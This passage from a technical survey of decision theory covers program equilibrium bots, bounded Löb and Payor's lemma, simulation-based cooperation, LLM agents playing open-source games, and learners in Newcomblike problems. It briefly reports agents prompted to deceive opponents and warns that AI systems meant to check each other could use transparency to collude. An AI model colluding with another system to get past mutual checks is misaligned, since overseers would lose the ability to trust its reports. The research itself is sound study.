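Modal agents respond only to what is provable about a program's moves, so they can't single out a program by its text. Barasz and colleagues still found three obstacles to ranking these agents.

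TrollBot cooperates with an opponent only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot, usually the better choice. This is an unfair problem in the previous section's sense, because the payoff depends on what the agent does in a different match. Barasz and colleagues show that such opponents are unavoidable, because if two modal agents ever act differently against the same modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

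Another difficulty is that whether a program counts as unexploitable depends on which opponents are allowed. JustBot, for example, cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, but a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can.

The last obstacle is WaitFairBot, a series of slower versions of FairBot that defect at more and more of the low-numbered worlds. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with the slower members, because its axioms are too weak to rule out the worlds where they defect.

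Barasz and colleagues suggest that nobody should expect to meet TrollBot or JustBot in practice, and that PrudentBot may be good enough for the opponents that do arise. They would like a formal version of this argument but do not have one.

### The link to Newcomb's problem

Barasz and colleagues call the source-code dilemma analogous to Newcomb's problem. The analogy is exact when the opponent is FairBot and the predictor is proof-based, because FairBot responds to provable cooperation in the same way that the predictor responds to provable one-boxing. The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 also rank the outcomes in the same order as the dollar amounts in Newcomb's problem.

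Modal UDT did not get the million against that predictor, so it also fails to establish cooperation with FairBot. Its search starts from the best outcome, which here is defecting while FairBot cooperates. This makes modal UDT defect at world 1, so FairBot cannot prove that modal UDT cooperates. PrudentBot avoids this because it never looks for a way to get 3 from an opponent that has passed both tests. But PrudentBot can't replace a decision theory, because it is a strategy for one game, and its rule names cooperation explicitly and ignores the payoffs.

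Critch uses FairBot to argue against CDT. Two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. What one prints doesn't affect the other, so CDT seems to recommend printing "defect". Yet no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. Critch concludes that a program whose code is visible can't treat its move as independent of its opponent's.

A defender of CDT can accept these facts. The person who submits a program influences the opponent's move, because the opponent reads what she submits. If she follows CDT and expects to face FairBot, she will submit a program that provably cooperates. CDT recommends defecting only if the choice comes after the opponent has read the code. The remaining disagreement, about advance commitment, is the same as in Newcomb's problem.

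### Programs with a limited search

No computer can run the original FairBot, because it may have to search forever for a proof. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, searches only proofs of up to k characters. If k is too small, two copies find no proof and defect. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens when k is large, and all of them got it wrong at first. Most expected the searches to end without finding a proof.

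They cooperate because of a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Write □ₙ for "provable in at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the proof system proves, for every k,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, as long as f(k) grows fast enough. For an efficient proof system, this means faster than the logarithm of k. The proof has four steps.

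1. Choose a function g that grows more slowly than f but still faster than the logarithm. Construct a statement ψ(k) that is equivalent to □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k).
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. The system can verify this and combine it with the definition of ψ to prove p(k). For large k, this takes at most f(k) characters, so p(k) is true by assumption.
3. Step 2 has shown that □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k), which is what ψ(k) says. One proof of fixed length therefore establishes ψ(k) for all large k.
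4. Applying that general proof to a particular k adds only enough characters to write k down, which is about the logarithm of k. For large k the total is below g(k), so ψ(k) has a short enough proof, and p(k) follows from step 3.

For two copies of FairBotₖ, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) is k. Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different limits, provided each cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The limits must also allow for the length of the opponent's code. The theorem shows that a large enough limit exists but does not give its size.

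Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the bounded program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They leave open what it does against CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. If the proof search is unlimited, the question can be answered with the method of worlds. At world 0, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. Because of this, neither has the proof it needs at any higher world, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

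A limit on proof length makes the problem harder because a system may be able to prove that a bounded search fails. Duclaux and colleagues solve it with a symmetry argument. They choose axioms that treat the two moves alike, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two must make opposite moves when they play each other. DUPOC is unexploitable, so it is the one that defects, whatever the limit. They checked this result in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. The argument relies on this symmetry, which other proof systems may lack.

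### Payor's lemma

Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses a simpler result by James Payor. If a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

1. The formula x → (□x → x) is always true, so □x → □(□x → x).
2. With the assumption, this gives □x → x.
3. The system has now proved □x → x, so it also proves □(□x → x).
4. The assumption then gives x.

This proof doesn't need the self-referential statement on which the proof of Löb's theorem relies.

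Let x mean that everyone in a group cooperates. Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) interprets □x → x as a statement of the group's trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. If each member cooperates when it can prove this statement, their rules together satisfy the lemma's assumption, so everyone cooperates. Critch estimates that such proofs are roughly three times as efficient as proofs using Löb's theorem.

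In provability logic, the new rule doesn't change how any member acts. Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, so each member acts as if it were looking for a proof that everyone cooperates. The lemma could be more useful in settings where Löb's theorem fails, such as reasoning with probabilities.

Demski (2026) adds in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend on which proof system each agent uses, even when all the systems seem trustworthy. This happens with the version of PrudentBot that uses PA for both tests, but simple FairBots are much less sensitive to this choice. Demski had earlier proved a probabilistic form of Payor's lemma in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, but was not yet satisfied that its assumptions were reasonable.

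### Programs that simulate each other

Proving what an opponent will do may be infeasible if the opponent is a large neural network. A program could run its opponent instead, but two programs that begin by running each other never finish. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution is to stop the chain of simulations at random. His program, ϵGroundedFairBot, cooperates without simulating its opponent with a small probability ϵ. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the simulated move.

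When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually ends with a program that cooperates outright. Every program further up the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. On average, the chain contains 1/ϵ programs. The drawback is that ϵGroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. With Critch's payoffs, DefectBot gets 1 + 2ϵ on average. If ϵ is below ½, this is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

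This method can fail with three players. Each program would have to simulate two others, so each simulation would start 2 − 2ϵ new ones on average. If ϵ is below ½, the number of simulations tends to grow and the process may never end.

Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program first draw a random number of steps, T. The program then simulates all the programs, including itself, but controls their random numbers so that they draw smaller values of T, so no chain of simulations can be longer than the first program's T. The programs must also store the results of earlier simulations, because otherwise the expected running time is infinite for small ϵ.

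If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can achieve nearly every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's general result. The players can coordinate their random choices, as long as each gets strictly more than the payoff the others could hold her to. Without a shared source, they cannot achieve some equilibria.

Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If the first pirate defects, she gets 14, unless the other two both hire lawyers, and then everyone gets 9. This threat would deter her if the others could reliably detect her defection. But she can submit a program that defects with probability ¾, based on a random number that stays the same throughout each opponent's simulations. Each opponent then detects a defection with probability ¾, independently of whether she actually defects. She averages 10.75 if they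 respond by hiring lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

Other designs have the same problem. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no programs that use their opponents' code only by running it can sustain cooperation among the pirates. The proof doesn't cover programs that threaten never to halt. CliqueBots, which compare the text of programs, could sustain cooperation here, so running opponents' code is more robust but loses some equilibria that comparing text allows.

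### Language models as players

Language models can read code without proving anything about it or running it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's policy.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked LLMs to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% when random strings replaced the names in the code, so it didn't depend on recognizing names such as "Tit for Tat". Models did worse on programs that use randomness. The task is easier than FairBot's, because the opponent here ignores the code of the program it is playing.

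In a second experiment, agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each run had ten stages, and in each stage the programs played ten rounds of the base game. The programs could read each other's code. Before writing a new program, each agent saw its opponent's previous one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

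In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over the ten stages and settled on variants of Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move. They inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other between stages. GPT-4o, which judged the programs, classed only 9.9% of those from the second stage on as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

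Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model a population in which types that earn more become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the simple payoff maximizers always took over.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether language models can reach a program equilibrium like FairBot's, because its programs played ten rounds at a time and could reward and punish past moves without reading any code. In a one-shot game, there would be no past moves to respond to.

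Duclaux and colleagues examine what happens when programs see only part of each other. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might have submitted. They prove that if every player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, the pure equilibria give the same outcomes as in the original game, so the players in a prisoner's dilemma defect. Testing an opponent on sample inputs can fail in this way, because a program may cooperate on the samples and defect in the real game.

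In their experiments, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged in an evolving population. They also treat this as a warning, because two AI systems meant to check each other's work could use the same transparency to collude.

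## Problems with chance and several steps

The universe programs in earlier sections make no random choices, so their predictors are always right. To model a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an analyst can write a probabilistic program, which makes random draws. EDT and CDT then become two ways of using the same program.

### Newcomb's problem with random draws

```
def newcomb():
    plan = random_choice("one", "both")
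    prediction = plan if chance(0.99) else opposite(plan)
    action = plan
    box_b = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    payoff = box_b if action == "one" else box_b + 1000
    return action, payoff
```

Here `chance(0.99)` is true in 99% of runs, and `plan` is the result of the agent's deliberation. The program draws the plan at random to represent the agent's uncertainty about what it will do, whereas Slepnev's universe program calls the agent.

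To evaluate one-boxing, an EDT agent runs the program many times, keeps only the runs in which the action is "one", and averages their payoffs. Out of 10,000 runs it keeps about 5,000, and box B is full in about 4,950 of those, so the average is $990,000. The same procedure for "both" gives $11,000.

A CDT agent replaces the line `action = plan` with `action = "one"` and reruns the program. The plan is still random, so box B is full in half the runs, and the average payoff is $500,000. With `action = "both"`, the average is $501,000. An FDT agent replaces the line that sets `plan`, which changes both the prediction and the action, so it gets the same two figures as an EDT agent.

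Overwriting the action gives CDT's answer only if the program generates events in causal order. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) uses a small language with random draws and an OBSERVE statement, which discards runs that fail a condition. Its version of Newcomb's problem has prizes of $10 and $1 and a predictor that is right 80% of the time. The program draws the prediction and the choice independently, then keeps 80% of the runs in which they match and 20% of the others. Among the remaining runs, one-boxing averages $8 and two-boxing averages $3.

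Overwriting the choice in this program also gives $8 and $3, because the OBSERVE line still discards most of the runs with a wrong prediction. A CDT agent who relied on the program would take one box. Without the OBSERVE line, the figures would be $5 and $6, and she would take both. The program has the right correlation between prediction and choice, but it comes from discarding runs rather than from a common cause.

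Di Lavore and colleagues argue that proper formalization dispels confusion, and the Monty Hall problem supports them. A contestant picks the middle of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens the left door to reveal a goat. Switching wins with probability 2/3. If the host instead opens the left door by accident, and the car happens not to be there, switching wins with probability 1/2. Written as programs, the two versions differ in how the host's door depends on the car, and everyone who accepts the same program gets the same answer. In Newcomb's problem, two people can accept the same program and still disagree about whether to discard runs or overwrite a line.

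### Altair's three algorithms

Altair's comparison is an early attempt to state decision theories as algorithms that take the same input. MIRI, the research institute where he was a fellow, published the paper in 2013 and called his formulation of TDT more precise than Yudkowsky's. Each of Altair's algorithms receives a causal network and returns the action with the highest expected utility. They differ only in what they first do to the network. EDT leaves it unchanged, and CDT cuts the arrows into the decision node. TDT adds a node for the output of the agent's decision procedure and intervenes on that node, as FDT does.

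Altair explains why physical causes can't replace the added node. His example resembles the earlier one with two calculators, except that an observer has confirmed that both machines multiply correctly but doesn't know the product they will show. Any common physical cause could affect the outputs only through the machines' states, which she already knows, so an ordinary causal network treats the outputs as independent. If one machine shows an odd third digit, the network still gives a 50% chance that the other will show an even one. Adding a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each machine, corrects this.

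In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a player gets 4 for defecting while the other cooperates, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 1 for cooperating while the other defects. If the opponent also runs TDT, both players get 3 by cooperating instead of 2 by defecting, so the agent gains 1 by cooperating. If the opponent's move is independent of the agent's, an agent that cooperates gets 1 less than it would by defecting, whatever the opponent does. A TDT agent therefore cooperates if it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to run TDT.

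Altair concedes that TDT, like FDT, has no general method for placing such nodes, so his statement of TDT is incomplete as an algorithm. That statement also covers only a single choice, as his versions of EDT and CDT do.

### A hidden state and repeated choices

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) extends EDT and CDT to agents that act and observe repeatedly. In its model, from 2015, the environment has a hidden state s. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, an observation that carries a utility u(e). The hidden state can influence both the percepts and the agent's actions, as a parasite might.

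The agent has a model μ of all this, which includes probabilities for its own actions. Every action must have some probability, so that an evidential agent can condition on it. For two steps, the model assigns a hidden state and a history the probability

μ(s) × μ(a₁ | s) × μ(e₁ | s, a₁) × μ(a₂ | s, a₁, e₁) × μ(e₂ | s, a₁, e₁, a₂).

The agent evaluates a policy π step by step. If h is the history so far and a is the action π prescribes next, the value of continuing with π is

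V(h, a) = Σ P(e) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

where the sum runs over the possible percepts. V(h, a, e) is the value of following π from the next step on, and is zero once the agent's fixed lifetime is over. An acceptable policy must also be time-consistent, meaning that at each later step the agent will still want to do what the policy prescribes.

Three theories fit this formula, and they differ only in the probability P(e) of the next percept.

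| Theory | P(e) | Calculation, summed over hidden states s |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | μ(e ∣ h, a) | μ(s ∣ h, a) × μ(e ∣ s, h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | μ(e ∣ h, π) | μ(s ∣ h, π) × μ(e ∣ s, h, π) |
| Causal | μ(e ∣ h, do(a)) | μ(s ∣ h) × μ(e ∣ s, h, a) |

Conditioning on π means conditioning on the agent's actions matching π for the rest of its lifetime. In all three theories, past actions are part of h and so count as evidence about the hidden state.

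The two-step product shows why EDT splits into two versions. To find the probability of e₁, the agent sums the product over everything that happens later. The factor for e₂ disappears because the probabilities of its possible values add up to 1. An action-evidential agent also sums over every possible second action, so the factor for a₂ disappears too. A policy-evidential agent keeps only the second action that π prescribes. The probability of that action is usually less than 1 and depends on s and e₁, so it changes the probability of e₁.

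For a CDT agent, intervening on the first action deletes the factor for a₁, and the factor for a₂ drops out of the sum as before. Intervening on the second action too would only delete the factor for a₂, which already has no effect on the result, so intervening on the whole policy gives the same probability as intervening on the next action. Everitt and colleagues prove this for any number of steps.

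CDT has a different ambiguity about what belongs in the hidden state. An analyst could drop the hidden state from Newcomb's problem and write only that $1,000,000 follows one-boxing with probability 0.99. An EDT agent's values would not change, but a CDT agent would now value one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. This is the same mistake as using the OBSERVE program for CDT. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question how to divide uncertainty between the hidden state and chance in general.

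### Looking first, and signing a contract

The values below come from the code notebook that Leike and Everitt wrote for the paper. For Newcomb's problem, the notebook gives the same four figures as the program above. In a version of the toxoplasmosis problem, half of all people have a parasite. Having the parasite has a value of −10, and petting a kitten has a value of 1. Of the people with the parasite, 80% would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of healthy people. An EDT agent values petting at −7 and refraining at −2, so she refrains. A CDT agent values them at −4 and −5, so she pets the kitten.

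If a problem has a second step, the agent can decide whether to gather information. In one example, she may look into box B for free before choosing.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
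| Look, take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if B is full | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if B is empty | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes and doesn't care whether she looks. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look. Looking and then taking one box is as good as any other policy by the policy-evidential formula, but it isn't time-consistent, because once the policy-evidential agent has seen what box B holds, she takes both boxes, as in the transparent version. Not looking is therefore worth $990,000 to her, and looking and taking both is worth $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing the contents. An action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000.

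The row for taking one box only if B is full gives a different value from the $990,010 that a similar policy was worth in the transparent version. There, the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, but in this model the contents are correlated with what she actually does after looking. An agent with this policy makes either prediction come true, so her policy is no evidence about which one the predictor made.

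In another example, the agent can first pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines her $2,000 for taking both boxes. The predictor hasn't acted yet, and it will certainly fill box B if she signs. All three theories value signing and then taking one box at $700,000. A CDT agent signs, because otherwise she expects only $501,000. An evidential agent refuses, because she expects $990,000 from one-boxing without a contract. She would still pay up to $10,000 for the contract, since it removes the predictor's 1% error, while a CDT agent would pay up to $499,000.

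### Where the two evidential versions disagree

The last example extends the toxoplasmosis problem. The agent may see a doctor, who charges 4 and cures her if she has the parasite. If she doesn't go and is healthy, she meets a kitten. If she doesn't go and is infected, she falls ill at once with probability 0.8, and otherwise meets a kitten before falling ill.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
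|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| No doctor, pet the kitten | −6.07 | −6.89 | −4.4 |
| No doctor, don't pet | −4.29 | −3.55 | −5 |

Action-evidential and CDT agents see the doctor, but a policy-evidential agent stays at home. Everitt and colleagues explain that, even before she meets a kitten, she treats the fact that she *would* refrain from petting one as evidence that she is healthy. An action-evidential agent counts refraining as evidence only once she faces the choice.

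This explanation is reasonable, but the formula produces the result differently. The model requires two actions in every history, so an agent who has already fallen ill must still take an "empty" action, labelled Y or N. The notebook gives each label probability 0.5, and each policy that skips the doctor prescribes N. Conditioning on the policy therefore discards half of the histories in which the agent falls ill at once, only because their meaningless label is Y.

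If N is the only label, the policy of not seeing the doctor and not petting is worth −5.12 to a policy-evidential agent, so she sees the doctor. With ten equally likely labels, the same policy is worth −1.30, because adding meaningless options makes illness look less likely.

Everitt and colleagues consider a related worry, that an agent might plan improbable actions for rainy days to make rain seem unlikely. They reply that most such plans aren't time-consistent, because when it rains the agent will usually prefer another action. But time-consistency can't rule out such a plan when no other action is better, as with the empty actions.

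The formula goes wrong because it conditions on the agent's actual history matching the policy, not on her having that policy. If she falls ill at once, she never meets a kitten, so her history is no evidence of how she would have treated one. With a single label, conditioning on the policy of refraining discards the 20% of healthy agents who pet the kitten but none of the infected agents who fall ill at once. Planning to refrain then becomes evidence for the parasite, raising its probability from 50% to 51%.

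To match the explanation, the analyst would have to represent the agent's disposition separately. Suppose 20% of infected people and 80% of healthy people are disposed to refrain, whether or not they ever meet a kitten. An agent who conditions on having this disposition assigns a 20% probability to having the parasite. Staying at home is then worth −2, so she doesn't see the doctor, regardless of the number of labels.

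### Which version should count as EDT

When an agent makes only one choice, her next action is her whole policy, so the two evidential formulas coincide. The one-shot definition of EDT therefore doesn't determine which formula to use when she makes several choices. Everitt and colleagues describe the options as conditioning on "what I do next" and on "the kind of agent I am". The best argument for the second option, the policy version, is that EDT requires agents to use all their evidence, and knowing how one would act later can be evidence.

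The action-evidential version can accommodate that argument. If an agent has learned that she is disposed to leave kittens alone, she can include this in h as an observation. The action-evidential formula then also gives −2 for staying at home. So this version better deserves the name. It applies the one-shot rule unchanged at every step, and it isn't affected by how many meaningless options the model contains.

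Neither version is updateless, since both recommend taking both boxes after looking. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) uses the name EDT for a rule that takes one box even when both boxes are transparent. This rule conditions on the agent's action but not on what she has seen, so it averages over full and empty boxes. It is closer to the updateless EDT described earlier than to either of these versions, and a reader who sees only that "EDT one-boxes in the transparent problem" could easily mistake a difference in definition for a disagreement about what the same theory recommends.

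The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) follow the action-evidential version, partly because it allows ways of reaching cooperation that CDT rules out. It also suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent already has an accurate model, including accurate probabilities for its own actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. The variant has to learn a single distribution over its percepts and its own actions. The analysis treats the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, because it is hard to guarantee anything useful about them in advance. An agent could instead learn which actions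 earn high rewards, without modelling itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies how such learners behave when the environment responds to their policy.

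## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

Most reinforcement learners try actions, record the rewards, and come to prefer the actions that have produced the highest rewards. Their usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state, the agent's action and chance, so it cannot represent a predictor that responds to how the agent tends to choose.

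Bell and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a self-driving car. A test car chooses a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving looks better because it prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. The manufacturer then sells many cars that always drive carefully. Once other drivers learn this, they cut the cars off more often, which makes journeys even longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The test compared the two styles only under a random policy, and the cars sold follow a different one.

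### Newcomb's problem as a decision process

A Newcomblike decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Unlike in a Markov decision process, T and R also depend on the agent's policy π, which gives each action a probability in each state. T(s, a, π) gives the probability of each next state s′, and R(s, a, s′, π) gives the probability of each reward. Both functions are defined even for actions that the policy never takes.

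Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has one state and prizes of 10 and 5. The predictor reads the agent's probability p of taking one box and fills the opaque box with probability p. The average rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5.

The policy as a whole therefore averages

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Whatever the agent's probability p of taking only one box, taking both yields 5 more. But the policy's average payoff rises with p, from 5 for an agent that always takes both boxes to 10 for one that always takes one. In a mechanised graph, the first comparison corresponds to intervening on the act and the second to intervening on the policy.

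In this version, the prediction and the act are separate random draws from the same policy. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process is enough to model the problem if the predictor instead foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. One-boxing then has the higher average reward, and a learner can discover this by trying both actions. This fits an earlier experiment in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), which tested unmodified learners on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma and found that they learned the actions with the highest expected utility.

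### Why value learners reach only ratifiable policies

A value-based learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth. In a problem with one state and no later rewards to consider, it updates the estimate after each reward r by

Q(a) ← (1 − α) × Q(a) + α × r,

where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate except for a small probability ε of exploring. A softmax learner takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where lowering the "temperature" β makes it favour the best action more strongly.

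If such a learner starts Newcomb's problem with p at one half, one-boxing averages 5 and two-boxing averages 10, so the learner two-boxes more often. This lowers p and both averages, but two-boxing stays 5 ahead. The learner ends up two-boxing almost every time for a reward of about 5, although always one-boxing would earn 10.

A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value learner's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable. They assume that the learner's estimates become accurate and that its probability of taking an action with a near-maximal estimate tends to 1.

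1. Suppose the learner's policy converges to π. Its estimates then converge to what each action is really worth under π.
2. Suppose π takes some action b with positive probability, although another action c is worth more under π.
3. The estimate for c eventually stays above the estimate for b by a fixed margin.
4. The learner therefore takes b with a probability that tends to zero, which contradicts step 2.

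The estimates do become accurate for several common learning rules if the learner never stops exploring, uses suitable learning rates, and faces rewards and transitions that vary continuously with the policy. This continuity also guarantees that at least one ratifiable policy exists.

Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem, so no learner that meets these conditions can settle on one-boxing. A learner that stops exploring can settle on it, because it may never find out what the second box would add. In that case, the theorem requires only that the actions it keeps taking be equally good.

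A policy can also be ratifiable but poor. Suppose an agent and its copy each choose a or b, and each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b is ratifiable, because the agent would get 0 by choosing a while the copy chooses b. A learner that begins with b may therefore never switch.

### Learners that never settle

Death in Damascus shows that learning may not converge even when the best policy is ratifiable. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death reads the probabilities with which the man chooses each city and draws his own destination from them. Escaping is worth 10 and dying 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which earns 5 on average. An ε-greedy learner can't settle on this policy because it always strongly favours one city. With 1% exploration, it averages about 0.2.

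A softmax learner can mix its actions evenly. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy in this variant is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They ran the learner at least 20,000 times for each value of k, with 5,000 steps per run and a temperature of n^(−k) after n steps. Always going to Aleppo would give an estimate of 5 for that action, so they counted a run as successful if the final estimate was at least 5.5. The learner reliably found the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

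Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which an even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, but a softmax learner close to that mixture tends to move away from it. They prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

They also consider rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the agent's own probabilities. The agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always playing rock guarantees a draw, and no policy averages more than 0, because wins and losses are equally likely and a loss outweighs a win. But always playing rock isn't ratifiable, since paper would beat the opponent's rock. An even mixture is ratifiable, but averages −3.

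In five runs with 1% exploration, the ε-greedy learner kept switching between rock, paper and scissors, and stayed with each for longer and longer. Five runs of a softmax learner also suggested that it doesn't converge, although Bell and colleagues have no proof for either learner. Even though it keeps switching, the ε-greedy learner does far better than the ratifiable mixture. At any moment it plays one move 99% of the time, so it mostly draws and averages about −0.09.

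### Replacing the policy-reader with a worst case

A learner could avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies, but Bell and colleagues leave open how practical that would be. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, takes another approach. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a *set* of probability distributions, and the agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set. The agent finds each policy's lowest expected payoff across the set and chooses the policy for which that payoff is highest.

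*Belief functions and decision theory* uses this rule to represent a predictor in three steps.

1. For each policy the agent might follow, write an environment with that policy built in as the prediction.
2. If the agent acts against the built-in prediction, give it an infinite reward, called Nirvana, and end the game.
3. Put all these environments into one set and evaluate each policy by its worst case.

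For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the set contains two environments.

| Agent's policy | One-boxing built in, box B full | Two-boxing built in, box B empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Each of the two environments has a fixed prediction and responds only to the agent's actions, not to its policy. A wrong prediction leads to Nirvana, which is never the worst case, so the agent evaluates each policy in the environment where the prediction is correct. It therefore takes one box.

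A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* objected that this looks like EDT with zero credence in mistaken predictions. The reply was that the two match in Newcomb's problem but differ elsewhere. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives an example, a version of evidential blackmail in which a homeowner has a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000 to termites. She receives a letter demanding $1,000 if she has termites or would pay, but not both.

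In this version of the framework, the probabilities of the outcomes may add up to less than 1. The missing probability is the chance that the agent contradicts the prediction, and it contributes zero loss instead of an infinite reward. The owner's expected losses are then as follows.

| Owner's policy | Paying built in | Refusing built in | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,990 | $0 | $10,990 |
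| Refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If the owner would pay but the environment predicts refusal, she gets a letter only when there are termites. Paying then contradicts the prediction, so that branch counts as no loss. This policy does worst when the prediction is correct, because she then pays $1,000 in 99% of cases and loses the house's value in termite damage in the other 1%. An infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay, while an EDT agent pays.

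### Predictions that the agent never gets to contradict

The encoding fails for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The problem arises when the environment's built-in policy takes both boxes on seeing that box B is full. Box B is then empty, so an agent that would take only box B if it were full never sees it full and so cannot prove the prediction wrong. The table assumes that every policy takes both boxes if box B is empty.

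| Agent's policy if box B is full | One-boxing on full built in | Two-boxing on full built in | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent expects an empty box whatever it would do on seeing a full one, so it rates the two policies equally, although the first would actually earn $1,000,000.

The encoding works if the predictor instead bases its prediction on what the agent would do on seeing an *empty* box. If the environment wrongly predicts two-boxing, the agent sees an empty box and can contradict the prediction by taking only that box.

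The failure does not occur in pseudocausal problems, where every policy worse than the best one differs from it in at least one situation that can arise under the worse policy. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* states a theorem that, for these problems, the lowest loss in the encoding approaches the lowest loss in the original problem as the weight the agent gives later games approaches the weight it gives early ones. According to *Belief functions and decision theory*, the encoding can handle problems where the agent must make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, as in blackmail, but it fails where the agent must make a good situation worse so that it can arise.

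A small chance of error by the predictor restores the right answer. Suppose the predictor fills box B 1% of the time even for agents who would take both boxes. With infinite rewards, any chance of a contradiction is enough to rule out the wrong environment as the worst case. In the version with missing probability, the agent may have to play repeatedly. The chance that an environment with the wrong prediction has not yet been contradicted is 99% after one game, 37% after 100 and about 0.004% after 1,000.

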